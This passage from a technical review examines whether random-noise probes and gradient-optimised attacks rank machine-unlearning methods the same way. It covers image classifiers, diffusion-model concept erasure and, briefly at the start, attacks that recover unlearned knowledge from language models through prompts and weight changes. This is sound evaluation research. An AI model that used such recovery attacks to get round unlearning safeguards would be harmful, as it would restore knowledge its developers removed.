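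They also ran six attacks that change the models' activations or weights. Three underlying factors explained 89 percent of the variation in success across all 11 attacks, so the attacks' results overlap considerably. This is only indirect evidence that results from optimised and simpler prompts agree on language models, because the figure covers all the attacks and does not compare those two kinds of prompt. The prose prompts are also deliberate attempts to get an answer, not random changes. Nearly all the models are checkpoints from different stages of eight training runs, so part of the overlap probably reflects how far unlearning had progressed.

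However, using any of these prompts changes the ranking considerably compared with using none. For the best checkpoint of each method, Spearman's rho between accuracy without an attack and accuracy under the most successful of the five prompts is only 0.31. ELM has the lowest accuracy without an attack (24 percent) and the second highest with one (38 percent). Without an attack, all eight methods score between 24 and 32 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so their order carries little information.

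ELM is also the exception in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), which used a quite different input change, placing related questions and answers before the test question. For RMU, NPO and two other methods, accuracy stayed at about 24 to 28 percent or fell further. ELM's accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, which suggests the same weakness as the earlier input change.

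Other studies from 2026 compare several input changes but leave the question open. *PPU-Bench* (2026) tests vision-language models with neutral random prefixes, paraphrases and jailbreak-style prompts, none of them optimised by gradient. *POPS* (2026) found that optimised prompts recovered more from an unlearned multimodal model than unoptimised ones did, but this result doesn't show whether the choice of prompt changes how unlearning methods rank. No published study appears to have computed the same unlearning score with both random and gradient-optimised input changes on the same language models and compared the rankings.

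### Noise and optimised probes for image generators

A comparison does exist for image generators. These models, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Unlearning in these models usually means concept erasure, which stops the model from drawing a certain object or style.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten objects and three art styles with seven methods, then tried to bring them back. Two of their probes optimise the input. Textual inversion fits an embedding to pictures of the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial prompt. A third probe adds extra Gaussian noise to the unfinished image after every denoising step, without optimising anything. The table shows the percentage of generated images in which a classifier recognised the concept. Lower is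 better, except in the last column, which shows how well the model still draws other concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Noise | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 13.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
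| ESD-u | 1.0 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 30.7 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |

Spearman's rho, calculated from these figures, is 0.71 between noise and textual inversion, 0.86 between noise and UnlearnDiffAtk, and 0.75 between the two optimised probes. Noise is therefore no more of an outlier than either optimised probe. The largest disagreement over a single method is between the optimised probes on RECE, which looks nearly as good as gradient ascent under UnlearnDiffAtk, at 7.2 percent, but fails badly under textual inversion, at 58.2 percent.

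Much of this agreement comes from easily separating STEREO, gradient ascent and Task Vector from the other methods. These three resist most probes, but they also damaged the model most, as the last column shows. Among the four methods that kept at least 70 percent accuracy on other concepts, rho falls to 0 between noise and textual inversion and to 0.4 between noise and UnlearnDiffAtk, but is 0.8 between the optimised probes. Four methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern resembles the CIFAR-10 results for OU@ε, where the two probes agreed on the top and bottom of the ranking but not on the middle.

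UCE accounts for much of the difference. It has the worst score of the seven under both optimised probes but does better than ESD-u and ESD-x under noise. UCE edits only the layers that connect the prompt to the image, so a probe that searches for a new prompt may exploit this weakness more directly than noise does. But ESD-x changes the same layers by fine-tuning and does worst under noise, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

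In the noise probe, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt at different noise settings and kept the one most similar to the concept according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The probe is therefore a small search for the worst case, whereas the averages used for image classifiers estimate typical behaviour. The probe also perturbs the unfinished image during generation, not the prompt.

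The amount of noise also affects how the methods rank. With an ordinary random sampler, the concept returned in 13.8 percent of images for ESD-u, 18.3 percent for UCE and 20.6 percent for ESD-x. The stronger probe, which uses no gradients, raised these figures to 27.7, 21.9 and 30.7 percent, so UCE replaced ESD-u as the method with the lowest rate.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested three methods with ordinary and adversarial prompts and found that they ranked in the same order both times. With ESD, the erased concept appeared in 26.5 percent of images for ordinary prompts and 66.7 percent for adversarial ones. The corresponding figures were 18.5 and 36.9 percent for UCE, and 15.0 and 14.8 percent for Receler. UCE did better than ESD with these prompts, but not with the optimised probes of Lu and colleagues. Receler's training includes adversarial prompts, which probably explains why its figure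 did not rise.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) solve the problem of matching sizes in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, though for changes to the model's internal activations, not its input. They took a few dozen internal features that respond to a concept in the original model and added the corresponding signal to the erased model. As a control, they assigned the same values to an equal number of other features chosen at random.

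For cats, the targeted change brought the concept back in 10 to 81 percent of images, depending on the erasure method, while the random change did so in at most 6 percent. Across all concepts and methods, the random change exceeded 14 percent only for bicycles erased with SDErasure, where it reached 44 percent, compared with 81 percent for the targeted change. The random change's near-zero results are good evidence that the direction of the change matters, but they are too similar across most erasure methods to rank them. The targeted change uses a signal from the original model, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model may therefore be building the concept from information they supplied.

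## What agreement and disagreement show, and how to test for them

In the published results for image classifiers and image generators, random-noise and gradient-based probes mostly rank the same unlearning methods best and worst, but sometimes rank the others differently. The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on what the probes have in common.

### Agreement between unlike measurements

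Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both the trait of interest and the method of measuring it. If two very different methods give similar results, a peculiarity of either method is unlikely to explain the agreement, which is called convergent validity. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows only that the measurement is repeatable, which is called reliability.

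Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Two PGD runs from different random starting points are almost the same measurement. PGD and Gaussian noise differ more, because noise uses no gradient, but both alter the same forget images. Accuracy on real photographs from neighbouring classes has less in common with either probe, so its agreement with them is stronger evidence.

A good measure should also not agree too closely with measures of other things, a requirement called discriminant validity. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, students rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the rating and the test score for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, so the scores mostly reflected the method.

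An equivalent study of unlearning would measure two quantities, such as collateral damage and leftover knowledge, using both PGD and noise for each. If damage under PGD agreed better with leftover knowledge under PGD than with damage under noise, the scores would mostly reflect the choice of perturbation. No published study appears to report all four scores for the same models.

A weaker check is to compare OU@ε with another measure reported by Ha and colleagues, which is how much of the forgotten class an attacker can rebuild from five images. On CIFAR-10, Spearman's rho between this recovery rate and OU@ε, calculated from the published scores, is −0.31 for PGD and −0.28 for noise. The two versions of OU@ε correlate much more strongly with each other, at 0.89. On CIFAR-100, however, OU@ε ranks the methods almost exactly as ordinary test accuracy does, so there is little evidence that it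 measures anything separate there.

### Faults that both probes share

Agreement between two probes cannot reveal an error that affects both in the same way. Suppose each score is the sum of the real damage, an error from the reference model that is identical under both probes, and an error specific to the probe. If these parts vary independently across methods, with variances of 1, 4 and 1, the two scores correlate at (1 + 4)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 0.83. But each score correlates with the real damage at only 1/√6 = 0.41, and averaging the two raises that correlation only to 0.43. Adding a third probe with the same reference model would not help much.

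An evaluator can look for such errors by changing one shared component at a time. For OU@ε, the most important component is probably the reference, since both versions compare the unlearned model with the original model's masked output. Recomputing both rankings against a retrained model would show how much they depend on the reference.

The choice of divergence for comparing outputs can also change how models rank. Suppose the target gives two retained classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One model outputs 0.6 and 0.4, and another outputs 0.999 and 0.001. The second model has the lower Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.033 against 0.063), but the first has the lower KL divergence from the target (0.226 against 0.367). PGD and noise could therefore agree on a ranking under each divergence, and that ranking could still reverse when the evaluator switches from one divergence to the other.

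The forget images are another shared component, because some images are easier to recognise whether or not a model has trained on them. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) addresses this problem for membership attacks by comparing an attack's outputs on forget images with its outputs on test images, and averaging over data splits in which every image is in the forget set as often as in the test set. If an attack labels one image "forgotten" 80 percent of the time and another 30 percent, regardless of the model's training, its apparent advantage is 0.5 when the first image is in the forget set and −0.5 when the two images change places, so the average is zero. This averaging guarantees the retrained model a perfect score against any attack.

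The same swap would work for perturbation scores in sample unlearning. The evaluator would unlearn one set of images and keep a second set out of training, then swap the sets and repeat the experiment. If the same set scores higher in both experiments, the difference comes from the images, not from unlearning.

Finally, very poor methods, such as the four that collapsed on CIFAR-100, raise the agreement between almost any two probes. The evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation using only methods that meet a minimum retained accuracy chosen in advance.

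### What different results suggest

Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations for disagreement between two measurement methods: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is quite plausible for unlearning, because the typical damage and the worst damage near the forget images may be separate properties. The table lists the main patterns an evaluator might find.

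| Result | Possible explanations | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Same order, similar scores | The score reflects the models, the probes reach similar images, or both share a fault | The original model's accuracy on both sets of images, and a repeat with another reference model |
| Same order, different scores | One probe is stronger, or typical and worst-case behaviour differ by a similar amount in every method | A range of sizes, to see whether a weaker attack gives the same scores as noise |
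| Same best and worst methods, different middle | Near ties, or real differences between similar methods | The change in the gap between two methods, measured over repeated runs |
| Only the gradient probe finds a problem | Rare behaviour that noise misses, or an attack strong enough to get this result from any model | The same attack on several retrained models |
| Only noise finds a problem | Noise larger than the attack, a failed search, or a search in the wrong direction | Noise within the attack's limit, more attack steps, and a search for the behaviour in question |
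| One probe gives all methods nearly the lowest or highest possible score | A perturbation of the wrong size, or methods that are really equal | A range of sizes, with the original model as a check |
| One method alone changes place | Training on the probe, an unusual decision boundary, or a bad run | A probe that the method's developers did not use, and repeated runs |

The original model is a useful check because it has not undergone unlearning. If a test of leftover knowledge cannot distinguish the original model from retrained models, it probably cannot distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones either, so a good score is weak evidence of unlearning.

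When noise reveals a problem that the gradient attack did not, this proves that the gradient search failed, but only if the noise stayed within the attack's limit and the attack was searching for the same behaviour.

A method that does well only on the probe used in its training resembles the defences against adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues defeated. According to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, researchers broke another 13 published defences in 2020. The developers had usually tested their defences against some attack, but later attackers could choose a different one.

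### Which ranking to trust when the probes disagree

Some researchers would trust the worst-case result. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) argue that people without a privacy guarantee care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves. They recommend strong attacks and worst-case measures, and found that methods that withstand a simple membership attack may fail against stronger ones.

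Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, add that testing randomly chosen samples underestimates the risk to the most vulnerable ones. Their attack targeted vulnerable images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after unlearning with a form of gradient ascent. It identified at least 20 percent of the forgotten images while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others.

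Average accuracy can hide a serious risk. At these rates, an attack tested on 1,000 forgotten images and 1,000 that the model never trained on would correctly flag 200 and wrongly flag 10. It would be right about 1,190 of the 2,000 images, or 59.5 percent, which is not much better than guessing. But 95 percent of the images it flagged would be forgotten ones, so the 200 people whose images it correctly flagged would have little protection.

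However, this argument is about the most exposed people and the strongest membership attacks, not about perturbations. An evaluator chooses separately whether to take the average or the maximum over images, perturbations of each image, attackers and training runs. Tu and colleagues take the maximum over attackers and the average over data splits. OU@ε with PGD attacks each image but then averages over all images, so it can hide a badly affected one. An evaluator could instead use random noise and report the most affected images. The privacy argument supports looking at the most affected images, but it supports a gradient search only if someone could carry one out.

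Naderloui and colleagues consider an attacker who can query the unlearned model and train similar models, but cannot inspect the unlearned model's internals. Such an attacker could compute perturbations on the similar models and try them on the unlearned one. A PGD attack computed directly on the unlearned model is probably too strong a test for this threat, and an attack transferred from another model is more realistic.

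Chance inflates a maximum taken over images. Suppose the unlearned and retrained models each recognise half of all possible noisy copies of every image, and the evaluator tests each model on 100 separate copies of each of 2,000 images. The largest difference between the models on a single image would be about 24 copies by chance alone. The evaluator can avoid this inflation by using half of the copies to select the most exposed images and the other half to measure them.

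The argument for average measures is that most inputs do not come from attackers. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) point out that worst-case tests may exaggerate the risk from regions so small that a random perturbation would almost never reach them, but they also criticise random tests for missing small regions that matter. A strict worst-case standard may also be impossible to meet. Hsu and colleagues write that making the unlearned and retrained models agree on every nearby image is as hard as perfect adversarial robustness.

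However, Gaussian noise is not a very good model of ordinary use, because users' photographs differ more in angle, framing and lighting than in independent changes to each pixel. Rice and colleagues also tested small rotations, crops, flips and changes of scale on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network's average loss was 0.45 under random changes of this kind and 5.6 under the worst ones they found. The average and worst cases therefore differ for realistic perturbations too, and an evaluator can choose the type of perturbation separately from whether to sample at random or search for the worst case.

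The dispute is easier to settle once the evaluator states a specific claim. If a company claims that its photo app still recognises the remaining classes after unlearning, the relevant test is average performance on realistic images, and a PGD ranking is at most a warning about unusual inputs. If a company claims that its payment system no longer accepts the face of a customer who has left, the evaluator should search for a perturbed image that the system accepts, because good average performance does not rule one out. Hsu and colleagues use this kind of system as an example because an attacker who finds such an image might gain access.

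A claim that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retrained one is stronger than either, since a reliable difference under any probe would refute it. Naderloui and colleagues test this claim separately from privacy, using a different attack for each. The privacy attack is meant to distinguish forgotten samples from samples that were never in the training data, and the other is meant to distinguish the unlearned model's outputs from a retrained model's.

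### Probes between random and worst-case

An evaluator does not have to choose between the two extremes. Rice and colleagues define a family of measures that includes both. If ℓ(δ) is the loss at perturbation δ, and δ is random, the measure is

(average of ℓ(δ)^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the highest losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum matters.

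Suppose 99 of 100 perturbed copies of an image have a loss of 0.1 and the last has a loss of 10. The measure is 0.20 for q = 1, about 1.0 for q = 2 and 6.3 for q = 10, and it approaches 10 as q grows. A second model with a loss of 1 on every copy scores 1 for every q. The first model is better on average (q = 1) but worse once q exceeds about 2.

Rice and colleagues found changes of this kind in real networks when they compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers under random perturbations and PGD, both limited to 0.03 per colour value. The table shows the loss for each, and lower is better.

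| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Images with random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Images attacked with PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained with PGD ranks last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first from q = 100 onwards. All the perturbations come from the same region, so a difference in allowed size cannot explain the change. These networks differ in training much more than most unlearned models do, but the same test would show at which q two unlearning methods swap ranks.

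The measure is hard to estimate at high q because random samples rarely include the perturbations that matter most. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, 500 random samples gave an estimate of 1.2, far below the 5.0 in the table. Rice and colleagues got the 5.0 with path sampling, which starts with random perturbations and gradually gives more weight to those with high losses, following the gradient with some randomness added. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. Since the method uses gradients, it can fail for some of the same reasons as PGD.

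Even q = 1,000 is far from PGD because the worst regions are extremely small. A region half as wide as the whole in each of 3,072 dimensions has about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the whole's volume. At q = 1,000, the losses in such a region would contribute only about 12 percent of their value to the measure.

For unlearning, the evaluator could replace the loss with the output difference that OU@ε measures. At high q, the measure would then approach the worst damage to the model's outputs, which standard PGD does not search for.

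A simpler option is to rank the scores of the noisy copies and report a high percentile. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses a similar idea, requiring a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. With 100 copies per image, an evaluator can estimate the 95th percentile reasonably well, but not the 99.9th.

### A procedure for comparing probes

The following steps would show whether a ranking depends on the perturbation and help to explain why.

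1. State the claim. It should name the quantity, the reference model and the people who might supply the inputs, since these determine which probe matters most.
2. Include the original model and several retrained models. If n retrained models set the upper limit of the normal range, another retrained model will exceed it with probability 1/(n + 1). Five models therefore give a false alarm one time in six, and 19 give one in 20.
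3. Match the sizes of noise and attack in more than one way. Useful options are noise within the attack's own limit, noise of the same length, and noise that causes the same error rate on the original model. If the ranking changes only under one kind of matching, size is a likely cause.
4. Repeat the test over a range of sizes. The smallest should change almost nothing and the largest should make the original model fail on most images. The attack's steps should grow with its limit.
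5. Vary the model attacked and the direction of the search. The gradient can come from the original, unlearned or retrained model, and the search can move towards the true label or away from it.
6. Add a probe between random and worst-case, such as q = 10 or the 95th percentile of the noise scores.
7. Repeat the experiment with new original models and new unlearning runs. Within each run, all methods should start from the same original model and receive the same noise.
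8. Before computing any scores, choose the methods to compare, the main probe settings, the rank correlation and the smallest difference that will not count as a tie.
9. Add a criterion that uses neither probe. For damage, this could be accuracy on real images close to the forgotten class. For leftover knowledge, it could be a new classifier trained on the model's features, with retrained models for comparison.

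The eighth step is necessary because the others create many possible results. Two probes, five sizes, two attacked models and two directions give 40 combinations. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of favouring a new method by luck, the chance that at least one would favour it is 87 percent. Real combinations are not fully independent, which lowers this figure, but a researcher who chose the main result after seeing them all could still mislead readers.

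Training the models takes most of the computation. Evaluating 100 noisy copies of each of 5,000 forget images requires 500,000 model evaluations, as many as ten passes through CIFAR-10's training images, without any updates to the model. By comparison, Grimes and colleagues calculate that one strong membership attack from earlier work needs more than 2.5 million unlearning runs for each method.

### An invented example

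Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of five class-unlearning methods does the least damage near the forgotten class. It measures damage as the difference between the original and unlearned models' outputs, with the forgotten class masked in both. All perturbations change each colour value by at most 0.03, and the gradient search is set up to maximise this damage measure. The outside criterion is the share of nearby retained test images that the original model classifies correctly and the unlearned model misclassifies. The laboratory averages ten runs of each method, and the damage scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs.

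| Model | Random, q = 1 | q = 10 | Gradient search | Real images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 19 retrained models | 0.10–0.13 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.30–0.37 | 4–6% |
| P | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1% |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 3% |
| R | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 6% |
| S | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 11% |
| T | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 8% |

The gradient search must have failed on T. It was supposed to find the highest damage in the region, but its result of 0.05 is below the average of 0.12 for random points there. Perhaps T's developers trained it on attacked images, which made its gradients useless. Because the gradient ranking includes this faulty score, its Kendall's tau of only 0.20 with the random ranking is not reliable evidence that the choice of probe matters a great deal.

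The laboratory then tests T on the perturbed images it found for the other methods and gets a score of 0.35. T moves from first place to fourth, its rank under random perturbations, and tau rises to 0.80. Most of the apparent disagreement came from one failed search. The new score is still a lower limit, because a better search might find more damage.

The remaining disagreement is over how Q and R rank. If the runs are independent, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.0045. Q's advantage of 0.03 under random perturbations and R's advantage of 0.15 under the gradient search are both much larger, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The two methods tie at q = 10. Q seems to do little damage in most places but a lot in a few, while R's damage seems more even.

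For ordinary use, the laboratory should prefer Q to R, and the results on real images support this choice. If attackers might supply the inputs, R is better than Q. P is better than both under every probe, so a laboratory that can choose any of the five methods could ignore the disagreement over Q and R. S does more damage than any of the retrained models under all three probes and on the real images, so the case against it does not depend on the perturbation.
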